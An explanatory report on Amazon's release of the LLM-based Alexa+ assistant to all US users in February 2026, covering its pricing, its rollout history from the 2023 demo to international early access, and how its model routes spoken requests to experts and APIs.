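# Amazon's release of Alexa+ to all US users in February 2026

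## What did Amazon release on 4 February 2026?

On 4 February 2026 Amazon opened Alexa+ to everyone in the United States. Alexa+ is a new version of the company's voice assistant, Alexa, rebuilt on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Amazon unveiled it in February 2025 and gradually admitted US users to an early access phase by invitation, from a waitlist or when they bought a new device. Tens of millions of people had joined by the time of the wider release, according to Amazon (2026). TechRepublic's *Amazon Expands Alexa+ AI Assistant to All US Users After Yearlong Rollout* (2026) called that release a major milestone in the effort to remake Alexa. With it, Amazon ended the waitlist and began charging $19.99 a month for Alexa+, except to members of Prime, its paid shipping and video membership, who get it at no extra charge. People who don't have Prime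 or pay the monthly fee can use a free text chat.

### From fixed commands to a language model

Most people know Alexa from smart speakers, which are voice-controlled loudspeakers with microphones and an internet connection. Amazon's are called Echo, and some have screens. The microphones stay on, but a small program on the device checks the sound only for the wake word, normally "Alexa". Once it detects that word, the device sends the speech that follows to Amazon's servers, where other software interprets the request.

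The original Alexa, which Amazon launched in 2014, turned speech into text and looked for the closest match among commands that engineers had defined in advance. "Set a timer for ten minutes" matched a timer command with one gap, for the length of time. Alexa filled the gap with "ten minutes" and started the timer. Small variations in wording did no harm, but a request that matched no command failed, so users had to learn what worked. Engadget's *Amazon's Alexa+ AI assistant is now free* (2026) describes the old assistant as requiring people to know keywords or key phrases. In practice, users learned rather few. *Amazon's Next-Gen Voice Assistant*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, notes that people relied on Alexa for timers, sports scores and music more than for buying things.

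A large language model (LLM), by contrast, is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers. Its developers set those numbers by training it on enormous amounts of text to predict the next token. A token is the unit in which an LLM reads and writes, either a whole word or a piece of one. Given all the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The program that runs the model picks one, usually a likely one, adds it to the end and repeats the calculation on the longer text. A thirty-word reply takes about forty of these steps.

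The prompt is everything the model receives before it starts to answer. For a household assistant, it includes the user's question, the company's standing instructions, the earlier turns of the conversation, and any facts about the household that seem relevant. An inference is one run of the trained model on an input. Inference does not change the model, so anything Alexa+ appears to remember about a family has to reach the model through the prompt.

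In an example from Engadget's article, a viewer asks for "historical dramas with strong female leads" and then adds, "recommend me something newer." The second request doesn't include a title, a genre or what the show should be newer than, so a list of fixed commands has little to match it with. An LLM can infer what the viewer means if the first request is still in its prompt.

An LLM produces only text, so to lock a door or book a table, the assistant needs APIs (application programming interfaces). An API is a defined set of commands that any program with permission can send to another program. For example, the maker of a smart lock offers commands for locking and unlocking it, and a booking service offers commands for finding a free table and reserving it. Amazon (2025) says Alexa+ can work with tens of thousands of services and devices.

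The original Alexa also used APIs, but it matched a person's sentence against a list to find the right command. Alexa+ relies largely on a model to interpret what the person meant, so people can phrase requests in far more ways. Because the model picks among probable tokens, it can also handle the same request well one time and badly the next, a kind of error that list matching did not have.

### Who gets what

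Prime members and their households get the whole assistant without a usage cap on Echo speakers and other Alexa devices, on Alexa.com and in the Alexa phone app. That includes the tasks Amazon advertises most heavily, such as ordering takeout, reserving a restaurant table, booking a ride or arranging a home repair. People without Prime can buy the same access for $19.99 a month, which is more than Prime itself costs. Fortune (2025) had reported both the price (as $20) and the free access for Prime members when Amazon unveiled the assistant a year earlier. Amazon calls the access "unlimited," but use must comply with the company's policies, and features for Ring, Amazon's brand of home cameras, need additional subscriptions.

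In February 2026, Amazon added Alexa+ chat, which is free on Alexa.com and in the Alexa app. Engadget's *Alexa+ is now available nationwide* called it a try-before-you-buy tier. Amazon limits how much each person can use it, but Tom's Guide's *Alexa+ now available for everyone* reported that the company would not specify the limit in either tokens or activity.

Accounts differ on whether the free chat has all the features of the paid version. Tom's Guide understood from Amazon that it does, within limits. Engadget described it as a text chat for asking questions and researching topics, and Amazon's own description is similar, listing quick answers, planning, research and new subjects to explore. That description does not mention home control or bookings, and Amazon reserves the phrase "full Alexa+ experience" for Prime members and subscribers, so it is safer to assume that the free chat offers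 only the narrower set of features.

A household with an Echo speaker but no Prime membership does not get Alexa+ free on the speaker. Thurrott's *Alexa+ is Now Generally Available in the US* reported this on the day of the release, and Amazon's help page, *Activate and Set Up Alexa+*, says there is "no free experience for Alexa+ on devices". The household can type to Alexa+ on a phone for free, but the speaker keeps running the original Alexa until someone pays.

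The help page applies the same rule to Fire tablets and to Fire TV, Amazon's software for televisions, which comes on plug-in sticks and inside some sets. Amazon dropped the rule for Fire TV on 19 August 2026, when it made Alexa+ free on all eligible Fire TV devices in the United States, with or without Prime (Mehta, 2026, *Amazon is giving Fire TV owners Alexa Plus for free*). The eligible devices, which upgrade automatically, include the current Fire TV Sticks, the Fire TV Cube, Amazon's Ember televisions and some sets from other makers such as Hisense and Panasonic.

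With the free television version, people without Prime can talk to Alexa+, search for films, view a front-door camera and tell it to lock the doors. According to Amazon, they still need Prime or the paid plan for Alexa Routines (several actions that run together from one command), access to specific moments in Ring recordings, and the advanced Home Modes, which automate devices around the house. The free offer did not include Echo speakers. The table shows the terms after that change.

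| Household | Echo speakers and displays | Fire TV | Alexa.com and the Alexa app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prime member, no extra charge | Full Alexa+ | Full Alexa+ | Full Alexa+, no usage cap |
| No Prime, $19.99 a month | Full Alexa+ | Full Alexa+ | Full Alexa+, no usage cap |
| No Prime, no subscription | No Alexa+ | Free since August 2026, without some features | Free text chat with a usage cap |

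Alexa+ was still free with a Prime membership on 20 October, according to *Amazon Prime comes with an Alexa upgrade you should know about* (Hively, 2026).

### How a Prime member upgrades

Users usually get Alexa+ by saying "Alexa, upgrade to Alexa+" to a device. They can also log into an Amazon account at Alexa.com or use the sign-up page on Amazon's store. Anyone who takes the $19.99 plan or joins Prime through one of Alexa's own channels receives Alexa+ automatically, but those who join Prime through other Amazon services have to activate it separately. After activation, the assistant introduces itself, asks for the user's name and interests, sets up a profile and offers to recognise the user's voice.

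Amazon began upgrading some Prime members to Alexa+ automatically in mid-January, some weeks before the general release, as Android Authority's *Amazon users now have three ways to access Alexa Plus* (2026) reported. Thurrott's *Amazon Starts Pushing Alexa+ to Prime Members with Echo Devices* quoted Amazon's email to members, which said "we will update the devices registered to this account" and that they need do nothing. Tom's Guide described the upgrade as voluntary, but these members could opt out only after it had happened, by saying "Alexa, exit Alexa+" to get the original Alexa back.

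One Prime membership covers everyone in a household, but Alexa+ does not support switching between Amazon accounts. Amazon therefore recommends that each adult in an Amazon Family, its arrangement for sharing Prime benefits, accept the upgrade from their own account. The family has to complete what Amazon calls wallet sharing before a second adult can receive the benefits.

### The announcement, before and after revision

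Amazon has slightly changed the text of its 4 February announcement. According to a note at the top of the page, dated 1 September 2026, the company updated it "to better describe the Alexa+ tier details". Thurrott quoted the original, and RTTNews' *Amazon Makes Alexa+ AI Assistant Available To Everyone In U.S* followed its wording closely. Both reports list unlimited access for Prime households, a price of $19.99 a month for others, and a free text chat with a usage-based limit. The revised page gives the same terms in different words, so it is good evidence of what Amazon offered in February, though not of the original wording.

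The revised page could still mislead readers in two places. According to its note, Alexa+ became free for Prime members in February 2026, but as Engadget correctly reported in August, it has always been free for them. The charge that began in February was for people without Prime, and RTTNews dated it to the Wednesday of the announcement. The page also lists only three ways to use Alexa+ and omits free access on Fire TV, which Amazon had introduced about two weeks before revising the page. A reader without Prime who owned a Fire TV Stick would think that Alexa+ was free only on a phone or in a browser.

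### Six hundred million devices

Reports on Alexa often give its size as 600 million devices. In January 2026 Amazon put the figure as "over 600 million Alexa-enabled devices purchased worldwide". Other descriptions are looser, including Amazon's own introduction to Alexa+, which has over 600 million devices "out there today", and DeepLearning.AI's article, which says Alexa resides in that many. But purchases include every speaker that its owner has since replaced, broken or put away, and a family with an Echo in three rooms counts three times.

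The figure is also global, while the February release covered only the United States. Thurrott reported that Canada and Mexico were still in early access at the time. By July, Amazon had opened Alexa+ to all customers in Canada and expanded early access to Brazil and six European countries. Mexico was still in early access.

Not every Alexa device can run the new assistant, either. Tom's Guide reports that Alexa+ works on Echo devices up to eight generations old, including the earbuds, the car accessory and the smart glasses, but not on first-generation Echo speakers. The number of devices that Amazon could have upgraded in the United States on 4 February is therefore well below 600 million, and the announcement does not include it. The 600 million figure does show that many of the people Amazon wanted to reach already had a suitable device at home, and those with Prime could use Alexa+ at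 no extra charge.

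## How did Alexa+ get from first demonstration to general release?

Amazon first demonstrated an Alexa built on a large language model on 20 September 2023, but it never released that version to the general public. The company rebuilt the assistant under a new head of devices, unveiled it as Alexa+ in New York on 26 February 2025, and gave the first users early access on 31 March. It released Alexa+ to all US users on 4 February 2026, more than 28 months after the first demonstration.

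### The Alexa that Amazon showed in 2023

Dave Limp, then Amazon's head of devices, presented the new Alexa at the company's second headquarters in Arlington, Virginia. He chatted with it about American football, turned away several times to address the audience, and resumed the conversation each time without repeating the wake word, according to notes Amazon (2023) posted during the event. Press Herald (2023) reported that Amazon mixed a live demonstration with pre-recorded video, and that Alexa also wrote a poem and suggested ideas for a date night.

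Another presenter, Charlie French, Amazon's director of smart home, went further and said people could now combine several household jobs in one request, such as turning on the television, colouring the lamps like the northern lights and having the dining room cleaned. French also called it "incredibly difficult" to connect this kind of AI to real homes, because every household owns different devices and gives them different names.

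Amazon said US customers would soon get a free preview on the Echo devices they already owned, even the original 2014 model. That preview never reached the public, and Alexa+ does not run on that model. Amazon's internal target for a test version was early 2024, according to Day and Gurman (2025) in *Amazon unveils its long-awaited AI version of the Alexa voice assistant*. Executives were so confident that they invited users to register their interest.

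### Why that version did not ship

Amazon missed its target by about a year. Goldman (2024) interviewed more than a dozen former employees for *How Amazon blew Alexa's shot to dominate AI*, the most detailed account of the problems. One former employee said the new Alexa failed Amazon's "go/no-go criteria", the conditions it had to meet before release. Like other language models of the time, it made up facts and sometimes produced offensive text.

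Several of the former employees blamed a shortage of training data. Alexa had hundreds of millions of users, but they spoke to it in short commands, so Amazon had few real conversations for training a conversational model and had to generate artificial ones. A former research scientist told Goldman that the Alexa model had been trained on 3 trillion tokens, compared with 15 trillion for Meta's Llama 3, and that most of the team's chips were from an older generation than the best then on sale.

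The way Amazon had organised Alexa made this worse. Separate divisions, each with hundreds of employees, handled the home, music, shopping and entertainment. Each wanted to fine-tune the shared model, or train it further on examples of its own tasks, but training a model on music requests can make it worse at controlling lights. A machine learning scientist from the home division described the search for a balance across 12 such areas as "almost a lottery". Former employees also said that Amazon repeatedly prioritised AI products for its cloud business, which earns much of the company's profit, over Alexa, which reportedly lost billions of dollars a year.

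Amazon disputed much of this. Its spokesperson called the scientists' information dated, said the company had hundreds of thousands of AI chips, and denied that Alexa had a lower priority. She also denied that privacy concerns had kept the Alexa team from using Claude, a family of AI models from Anthropic, in which Amazon had invested $4 billion. She declined to give evidence of how the new Alexa used Claude. Amazon said small groups of customers were still testing the conversational mode from the 2023 demonstration.

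Goldman's sources were anonymous and had all left the company, some after layoffs, so they may have had reason to judge it harshly. But Day and Gurman later reported much the same on the central point. Some early testers thought the new Alexa fell short of ChatGPT, others complained that it gave long-winded answers, and some devices stopped working altogether in internal tests. Amazon held back partly because it thought it might have only one good chance to win people over.

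Panos Panay, who came from Microsoft to replace Limp in autumn 2023, gave Amazon's side the day after the New York event. Patel interviewed him on The Verge's podcast *Decoder*, in *Amazon’s Panos Panay on the long road to Alexa’s AI overhaul*. Panay said people kept asking why Amazon didn't just give Alexa an LLM for a brain. He answered that it would talk at length and "everything else breaks". Amazon had to keep thousands of connected services working on as many of its customers' existing devices as possible.

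Panay disputed that the work had gone slowly, saying, "We didn't move slow." But he also said that Alexa had been "in a lot of different places" inside the company when he arrived. He set up one team for engineering and another for the product, each with a clear owner, and said that this kind of clarity quickly changes how fast a team moves. His account supports the former employees' complaint about divided responsibility, even though he was describing a success. He joined after the 2023 demonstration, so his account explains the rebuilding better than it explains why Amazon had promised a preview "soon".

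The dispute over whether the Alexa team was allowed to use Claude is harder to settle. Alexa+ used Anthropic's models alongside Amazon's own when Amazon unveiled it in February 2025. *Amazon's new AI-powered Alexa is finally here* (Goldman, 2025) describes this mix as an apparent shift from the custom-built model of 2023. But it doesn't establish what the team was allowed to use a year before the unveiling.

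### The New York event

Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, opened the event on 26 February 2025, and Panay led it. Amazon presented only Alexa+ and no new hardware, whereas Limp's events had been known for dozens of new gadgets, including an Alexa microwave.

The assistant was not finished. Panay told Patel that colleagues had pointed this out and that he went ahead with the event anyway, knowing he could change his mind until the invitations went out. Goldman noted that the Washington Post had reported shortly before the event that wrong answers to test questions were delaying the public release.

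Panay called the event the riskiest of his career because the demonstrations used the real product, with no backup. He thought the only product video was a segment on features for children. But Day and Gurman described a demo video in which Alexa booked concert tickets and restaurant tables and texted a babysitter, so the show may have contained more recorded material than Panay remembered. At least one mistake suggests that other parts were live. Engadget's *Alexa+ is a smarter, more conversational AI version of Amazon's digital assistant* reported that when Mara Segal, director of Alexa, asked about a homeowners' association document, Alexa talked over her and gave the right answer only after a second request.

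### Early access began in March, not February

Sources disagree about when people outside Amazon first got Alexa+. MacRumors' *Amazon's Alexa+ Arrives in the UK, Free During Early Access* (2026) dates the testing from February 2025, but that was the month of the announcement. iPhone in Canada's *Alexa+ Early Access Debuts, But Key Features Missing For Now* (2025) reported on 31 March that early access had launched in the United States that day. This matches the plan Panay gave in New York to start in March and continue "in waves". It also matches Amazon's statement in January 2026 that Alexa+ had launched nine months before, which points to the end of March or the start of April.

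Alexa+ was first offered on four Echo models with screens, the Echo Show 8, 10, 15 and 21, which Tom's Guide's *Amazon Alexa Plus event* (2025) listed on the day of the announcement. People who bought one got priority, and those who already owned one could sign up and wait. Once Amazon gave a household access through its display, Alexa+ also became available on the household's other compatible Echo devices. Panay told Patel that Alexa+ was better with a screen and that he hoped people would buy displays for the experience, not "because I want to sell another device".

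Amazon notified people by email and through their devices when they could join early access, and they then had to opt in. Early access was free with or without Prime, according to Vice (2025).

Alexa+ reached a million customers over the summer of 2025. That autumn, Amazon made it much easier to get, at least for people willing to buy hardware. *Amazon alexa plus availability early access* reported that the company announced new Echo devices with the assistant available out of the box and also offered it to buyers of its new Fire TVs.

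### The features that came late

On 31 March, Alexa+ lacked several features shown at the New York event. The Washington Post had seen internal documents that put some of them at least two months away. According to Engadget's *Alexa+ is out, but missing a lot of features Amazon demoed*, early users could not order takeout through the delivery service Grubhub, order groceries, brainstorm gift ideas or have Alexa make up a story for their children. Alexa+ also could not recognise family members by camera and remind them of their chores, and it had no web browser version. TechRadar's *Alexa Plus has started rolling out to users* gave a similar list.

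Panay had told Patel in February that most features would be ready for the preview and that a few would come later. But food delivery and a browser version were important features for an assistant that Amazon was promoting as able to get things done anywhere.

The browser version, Alexa.com, opened to all early-access customers in January 2026, about nine months after the launch. Grocery shopping was also available by then, since Amazon described asking Alexa to plan a week of meals and put the ingredients in an Amazon Fresh or Whole Foods cart. MacRumors listed takeaway orders among the things Alexa+ could do in March 2026. When Amazon revised its original announcement that July, it named Grubhub and Uber Eats as delivery services and did not mention the children's stories or the chore reminders.

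In that revision, Amazon still described one of the most ambitious features as something to come. In New York, the company had shown Alexa+ arranging an appliance repair by clicking through Thumbtack, a website for hiring local tradespeople, as a person would. Patel noted that the feature wasn't quite ready. MacRumors included home repairs in its March 2026 list, but four months later Amazon still wrote that Alexa+ "will be able to" find the repairer on the web, book the visit and report back without supervision.

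### Alexa.com and the general release

Alexa.com let early-access users type to the assistant on a computer, with the chat next to controls for their lights, locks, thermostats and cameras. They could upload documents, emails and pictures, and ask Alexa to add the dates in them to a calendar. Conversations and preferences carried over from their other devices, so they could plan dinner at a desk and then have an Echo Show read out the recipe in the kitchen.

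About a month later, on 4 February 2026, Amazon ended early access in the United States, just over ten months after it had begun.

### Canada, Japan and the rest of the world

By the time of the US release, Amazon had also begun early access in Canada and Mexico. Thurrott (2026) reported that Mexico joined on 22 January with the first Spanish version, though T3's *Alexa Plus is now available to everyone in the US* mentioned only Canada. Ten more countries followed in Europe, South America and Asia-Pacific between March and October. The table gives the dates and prices that Amazon published on 28 October 2026. Outside the United States and Canada, the prices apply only once early access ends.

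| Country | Early access began | General release | Monthly price without Prime |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 31 March 2025 | 4 February 2026 | $19.99 |
| Canada | 20 November 2025 | 11 June 2026 | C$27.99 |
| Mexico | 22 January 2026 | – | 399 pesos |
| United Kingdom | 19 March 2026 | – | £19.99 |
| Italy | 15 April 2026 | – | €22.99 |
| Spain | 23 April 2026 | – | €22.99 |
| Germany and Austria | 7 May 2026 | – | €22.99 |
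| France | 26 May 2026 | – | €22.99 |
| Brazil | 18 June 2026 | – | R$99.90 |
| Australia | 6 August 2026 | – | A$29.99 |
| India | 16 September 2026 | – | ₹2,000 |
| Japan | 29 October 2026 | – | ¥3,000 |

Alexa+ went from early access to general release in Canada in under seven months, faster than in the United States. Quintet (2026) reports in *Amazon Just Opened Alexa+ to All Canadians. Here’s What’s Changed* that the Canadian terms follow the American ones. Alexa+ works in English and French there. Some households would lose Alexa+ after the general release. One reader commented under the article that Amazon had emailed to say their Echo Dot would "become stupid again" in 30 days, presumably because the household did not have Prime.

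No other country had reached general release by late October, although Mexico and the United Kingdom had by then been in early access longer than Canada was. Amazon has not said when early access will end in any of the remaining countries.

Part of the work in each country is adapting Alexa+ to the local language. For Japan, Amazon gives the example of *daijōbu*, which can mean "I'm fine", "yes, please" or "no, thank you" depending on the situation. An assistant that misinterprets it may place an order that someone has just declined.

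Amazon also needs local companies to carry out tasks, and their services have tended to become available after the assistant does, as in the United States. MacRumors reported that Britain started with restaurant bookings through OpenTable, and that the delivery service Just Eat and the salon-booking service Treatwell were due later. British users also waited until July for Alexa.com, according to *Alexa.com is officially live in the UK* (Wilmot, 2026). In Japan, Amazon plans restaurant bookings through Tabelog, food from Uber Eats and Demae-can, and tickets from Ticket Pia, but none was ready when early access began.

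Customers in Japan can join early access by buying a new Echo or Fire TV device, or by registering a compatible one and waiting for an invitation. Early access is free. Afterward, Alexa+ will cost 3,000 yen a month, or nothing extra for Prime members, as ケータイ Watch's *アマゾン「Alexa+」、提供開始 月額3000円でプライム会員は無料* (2026) also reported.

Terms will be stricter in India, where members of the regular Prime plan will keep free access to Alexa+, but those on Prime Lite or Prime Shopping Edition will have to pay 2,000 rupees a month, the same as people without Prime. Amazon plans to bring Alexa+ to more than ten further countries in 2027.

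## How does Alexa+ turn a spoken request into an action?

Alexa+ turns speech into text and adds facts about the household. A large language model then chooses which part of the system should handle the request, which command to use and which details to put in it, and ordinary software carries out the command. Sai Rupanagudi, who leads the product team for Alexa AI, and Luu Tran, an engineer, both helped rebuild the assistant and explained this process in December 2025 at AWS re:Invent, the annual conference of Amazon's cloud business. Kazuya published a machine-made transcript of their talk in *AWS re:Invent 2025*. Some words in it may be wrong, but the order of the steps is clear.

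### Feeding Daisy

Rupanagudi has a cream golden retriever named Daisy. Someone comes by to feed her during working hours, and a Ring camera points towards her food bowl. Rupanagudi asked Alexa to "let me know if Daisy is not fed by noon", and now gets a notification any day nobody has fed her by then. The request leaves out much of what the assistant needs to know, including that there is a camera and who Daisy is.

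Alexa+ first uses speech recognition to turn the request into text. It then looks up stored information about the household, including that Daisy is a golden retriever and that there is a Ring camera. It also looks up the time zone of the device that picked up the request, to determine when noon is.

These facts go into the prompt, and the model first chooses what should handle the request, a step called routing. The options are mainly what Amazon calls experts, which Panay defined as "groups of systems, capabilities, APIs and instructions" that each do one type of task, as SiliconANGLE's *Amazon debuts LLM-powered Alexa+ with expanded automation features* (2025) reported. The model can also pass a request to a separate AI agent. Amazon's *Introducing AI-native SDKs for Alexa+* (2025) gives two examples, the music generator Suno and a maths tutor that Amazon built with tools from the software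 company Wolfram.

For Daisy, Tran said, the model might pick an expert for notifications, reminders or calendars. If it picks reminders, it then chooses that expert's API for creating a reminder and fills in the parameters, which are fields for the details. Tran listed a reminder's parameters but not the values Alexa+ gave them, so the values in this table are illustrative.

| Parameter | Value for Daisy | Where the value comes from |
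|---|---|---|
| Time | Noon | The request |
| Condition | The camera has not shown Daisy eating | The request and the list of household devices |
| Frequency | Every day | The request |
| Recipient | The person who asked | The user's account |
| Message | "Nobody has fed Daisy yet" | The model's own wording |

If the model misses the daily repetition, the reminder goes off only once. Some requests leave much more for the model to supply. *New developer tools to build LLM-powered experiences with Alexa* (Yoshitake, 2023) gives the example of a customer who asks for lights "like a misty forest". The model has to choose three colours and an energy level, none of which appear in the request or in any record of the home.

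The model's output names a command and its values. Other software reads this output and calls the API, and Alexa+ has about two seconds to acknowledge the request. Each day after that, the system has to recognise a cream golden retriever eating before noon, and send a notification if it doesn't detect one. A failure is hard to notice because Rupanagudi gets no notification when someone feeds Daisy on time, and would also get none if Alexa+ had never created the reminder.

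Some requests need several API calls in a row. In February 2025 Amazon gave the example of booking lunch at a favourite restaurant and then texting the plan to a friend. In the design Yoshitake described, the software builds a prompt, makes the call that the model predicts, and repeats these steps until the task is complete.

### When the model picks the wrong expert

Tran thought routing was probably the most important and difficult step, because a mistake there is hard to recover from. Once the model has picked an expert, it chooses only among that expert's APIs. If it picks the calendar expert for the request about Daisy, the closest command may be one that creates an event at noon. The model can fill in every parameter sensibly and the command can run without an error, but the resulting calendar entry will appear whether or not Daisy has eaten. No later step is likely to catch the mistake.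 A wrong parameter, such as one o'clock instead of noon, usually does less damage, and the user can correct it in a sentence.

Errors also compound, as Tran pointed out. Suppose, for illustration, that choosing the expert, choosing the API, filling in the parameters and carrying out the command each succeed 98% of the time. If their errors are independent, all four succeed together about 92% of the time (0.98⁴). A household that makes 20 requests a day would then see one or two failures daily. Booking lunch and texting a friend might take eight such steps, which would lower the success rate to about 85%. For four steps to succeed together 98% of the time, each would have to succeed about 99.5% of the time.

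In practice, errors are probably not independent, since an ambiguous request can cause errors at several steps. If all the errors fell on the same requests, all four steps would succeed 98% of the time. Amazon says that when an outside service needs more information, Alexa+ first looks for it in the context and then asks the customer if necessary. Asking can fill in a missing number of guests for a restaurant booking, but it doesn't help if the model has chosen the wrong expert with high confidence.

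### Why more examples lowered accuracy

Amazon's engineers first tried to raise accuracy by adding examples to the prompt, each pairing something a customer might say with the API call it should lead to. According to Kazuya's transcript, this helped at first, when models were less capable than they are now. But the engineers kept adding examples as they found bugs, and accuracy fell.

Tran explained that the model had begun to follow particular examples too closely. Its attention is also limited, so irrelevant text in the prompt can make it miss the relevant parts. Sometimes an example that fixed one bug contradicted an example that fixed another. The engineers eventually removed many of the examples.

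Giving the model facts about the household caused similar trouble. To turn on the right light, the model needs a list of the lights in the home. But that list made it less accurate when someone asked for music. Tran compared the work to squeezing a balloon, because a fix for the smart home would cause a problem elsewhere.

Leaving facts out is also risky. Rupanagudi described how an LLM might respond to "it looks dark in here" by trying to turn on a light that doesn't exist, and Tran warned that a model might act as if a home with five speakers had 67. It may then try to play music on a speaker that doesn't exist. A music request needs the list of speakers but not the list of lights, and the system has to select the right facts before it is clear what the person wants. For outside services, Amazon says that Alexa+ reviews the conversation for tools it has already used, extracts details such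 as times and user information, and builds a "focused prompt" before it calls a tool.

Clearer APIs let the engineers remove some of the text. If a command's purpose is obvious, the model doesn't need an example of when to use it. Tran said it was even harmful to tell the model to use a command named "create reminder" to create a reminder, because the instruction takes up the model's attention and adds nothing.

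In 2023, Amazon advised developers to do much of what Tran later warned against. Yoshitake asked them to supply examples of when to call their APIs, and one sample had the name "Restaurant Reservations" and the description "Use this to book restaurant reservations". Amazon's *Alexa+ MCP Design Guide*, last updated in July 2026, is closer to Tran's advice. It recommends naming a tool after what the customer wants, so "post_reservation" becomes "book_restaurant". For smart-home devices, Amazon prefers the description "Fill the pet's food bowl" to "fillBowl".

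The design guide still recommends long descriptions. Its model description for a hotel search begins with an instruction to use the tool when a customer is searching for hotels, the kind of obvious instruction Tran had called harmful. It also includes a detail the model could not learn from the tool's name, which is that a different tool confirms bookings. The extra words may be worthwhile when Alexa+ has to choose among many companies' tools for the same request.

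Tran gave no accuracy figures, so the talk doesn't establish how much any of these changes helped or hurt.

### A routing test with 584 tools

Gillespie and Perry (2026), in *Scaling Enterprise Agent Routing*, measured a similar problem outside Amazon. They work at Superhuman, the company behind Grammarly. Their catalogue comes from an assistant for office work that people already use, and it contains 110 agents with 584 tools. Each agent is a bundle of tools, much like one of Amazon's experts. Some only report the weather, while the Gmail agent has more than 15 actions.

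Gillespie and Perry had an LLM write 4,105 requests. Some named the tool, such as "send a Gmail", and others only described the need, such as "email the team about Monday's deadline". The main results cover the second kind. Three models chose tools for these requests, first from 10 agents with 51 tools and then from larger and larger catalogues.

Several tools can be right for one request, so the study used the F1 score, which combines precision, the share of the model's choices that were right, with recall, the share of the right tools that the model chose. F1 is twice the product of the two divided by their sum, so it is low if either is low.

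| Model | F1, 51 tools | F1, 584 tools | F1, 584 tools cut to a shortlist of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 58.2% | 42.1% | 52.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 63.7% | 40.6% | 51.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 66.3% | 45.9% | 55.9% |

The scores fell by 16 to 23 percentage points as the catalogue grew, mostly because the models missed tools that would have worked. GPT-5.4's recall fell from 55% to 37%, and its precision only from 68% to 60%. The F1 score fell almost as much, from 58.2% to 43.3%, on 731 requests whose target tools were present at every catalogue size, so harder requests do not explain the drop.

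A model loses F1 points for missing a suitable tool even when it finds another, so a score of 42% does not mean that 58% of requests failed. With the full catalogue, GPT-5.4 found at least one right tool for 69% of requests.

The shortlist in the last column recovered 10 to 11 points. A program turned the request and the tool descriptions into embeddings, lists of numbers that lie close together when texts have similar meanings, and gave the model only the 20 tools closest to the request. On the 731 fixed requests, the shortlist added only 3.1 points, so the benefit seems to depend a good deal on the mix of requests. A shortlist based on matching words gave worse results than no shortlist, because many office tools use the same vocabulary.

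A model can make mistakes even when the right tools are among its candidates. When Gillespie and Perry made sure that the 20 candidates included every right tool, the score fell from 79% to 69% as the catalogue grew. This was partly because the average number of right tools per request rose from 1.6 to 3.2, so the models had more to miss. The models also confused similar tools.

The study then used 1,435 real user requests, for which three linguists had judged the possible tools. The shortlist raised scores from 28%–36% with the full catalogue to 44%–46%. The real requests included misspellings, fragments and unclear wording that the artificial ones lacked.

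Gillespie and Perry also tried routing in two stages, as Alexa+ does. The model first picked a group of tools, then a tool within it. In about 17% of cases it failed to pick a group containing a correct tool, so the second choice could not succeed. This supports Tran's view that it is hard to recover from choosing the wrong expert. Two-stage routing still scored 47.9%, better than choosing from all 584 tools at once but worse than using the shortlist.

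The evidence that extra examples do harm is weaker. Adding examples, tags and longer descriptions changed tool-selection scores by less than one point, which suggests that more text helps little but does not confirm that extra examples do harm. The order of the text mattered somewhat, as Tran had also found. Tran said that models give more weight to instructions near the end of a prompt, whereas the models in the study chose tools near the start of a list more often.

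The study did not test Alexa+, so its percentages can't be applied directly. The study's office catalogue included close substitutes such as Gmail and Outlook, whereas lights and music are easy to tell apart. But reminders, notifications and calendars overlap, and Alexa+ connects to tens of thousands of services and devices. Many of those can share an API, so the model doesn't have to choose among tens of thousands of separate commands. Routing is still likely to get harder as the catalogue grows, as the study found.

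### How outside services join the catalogue

Amazon is adding more services to Alexa+. In July 2026, it announced support for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets AI assistants find and use outside tools. Amazon's *Alexa+ launches new ways to build experiences* (2026) named Canva, Lyft, Priceline and Virgin Atlantic among the first companies that would build with it. Amazon says it keeps a registry of the available tools, uses an AI model to determine when to call them, and coordinates the process with a program called the orchestrator.

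By default, customers have to name an outside company's service in their request. This avoids much of the routing problem. In Gillespie and Perry's study, the models scored above 90% at every catalogue size when the request named the tool. Amazon lets customers leave out the name if the service meets a high quality standard or belongs to one of Amazon's categories, such as food ordering. Amazon's *Alexa+ Add-ons*, updated on the same day as the design guide, implies instead that users never need to remember a brand name. The guide's description is more specific and probably closer to how the system works.

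Customers get the same basic experience from all services in a category. Amazon's *Overview of the Category SDK* explains that Amazon provides the dialogue and that companies can connect their own APIs through predefined interfaces. The restaurant interface, for example, has actions for checking availability and for making, changing or cancelling a reservation. Alexa+ can use the same actions with different booking companies.

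The design guide also advises companies to accept all the details of a request in one call. For example, a single search should handle a request for a pet-friendly hotel in Austin with parking, on certain dates and below a certain price. Separate commands for listing cities, finding hotels and filtering them would add steps, each of which could fail. If no room is free, the tool should return nearby available dates instead of just an error message, so that Alexa+ can suggest them.

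Device makers can now also connect more unusual features. Amazon's example is a washing machine with 30 cycles. A customer says that a child's soccer jersey needs a deep clean but that the label allows only cold water, and Alexa+ selects a cold-water enzyme cycle with an extra rinse and a low spin. This is an illustration from an announcement, without test results, but it shows that the model may find the right machine easily and still have to choose among 30 similar settings.

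When a company has no suitable API, Alexa+ can sometimes use its website instead.

### The same lights every time, but not the same jokes

An LLM can respond differently to the same request, which people welcome in conversation but not when they want to turn on a light. Tran said it was unacceptable for Alexa+ to play the right music on the right speaker only most of the time. But if someone says "Alexa, I'm bored", a good reply might be to offer music one day and return to an earlier chat about travel the next.

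The engineers first made the system faster and more accurate, but it became more robotic. They then had to undo some of that work and allow more variation. Tran said the balance was very hard to get right, partly because Alexa+ has to act as both a tool and a companion, sometimes in the same conversation.

One way to reduce the conflict is to vary the assistant's words but not its actions. Amazon lets customers choose from four personality styles, Brief, Chill, Sweet and Sassy, which change the assistant's tone but not what it can do. Similarly, outside companies supply data to Alexa+ but can't script the spoken reply it composes. A booking service, for example, can make sure it returns the right price but can't control how Alexa+ words the reply.

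### Answers from household data and the news

Alexa+ uses grounding, which gives the model current or household facts to answer from, because a model's training data ends at some date and doesn't include a family's calendar or last night's football result. The usual technique is retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of documents for relevant passages and adds them to the prompt.

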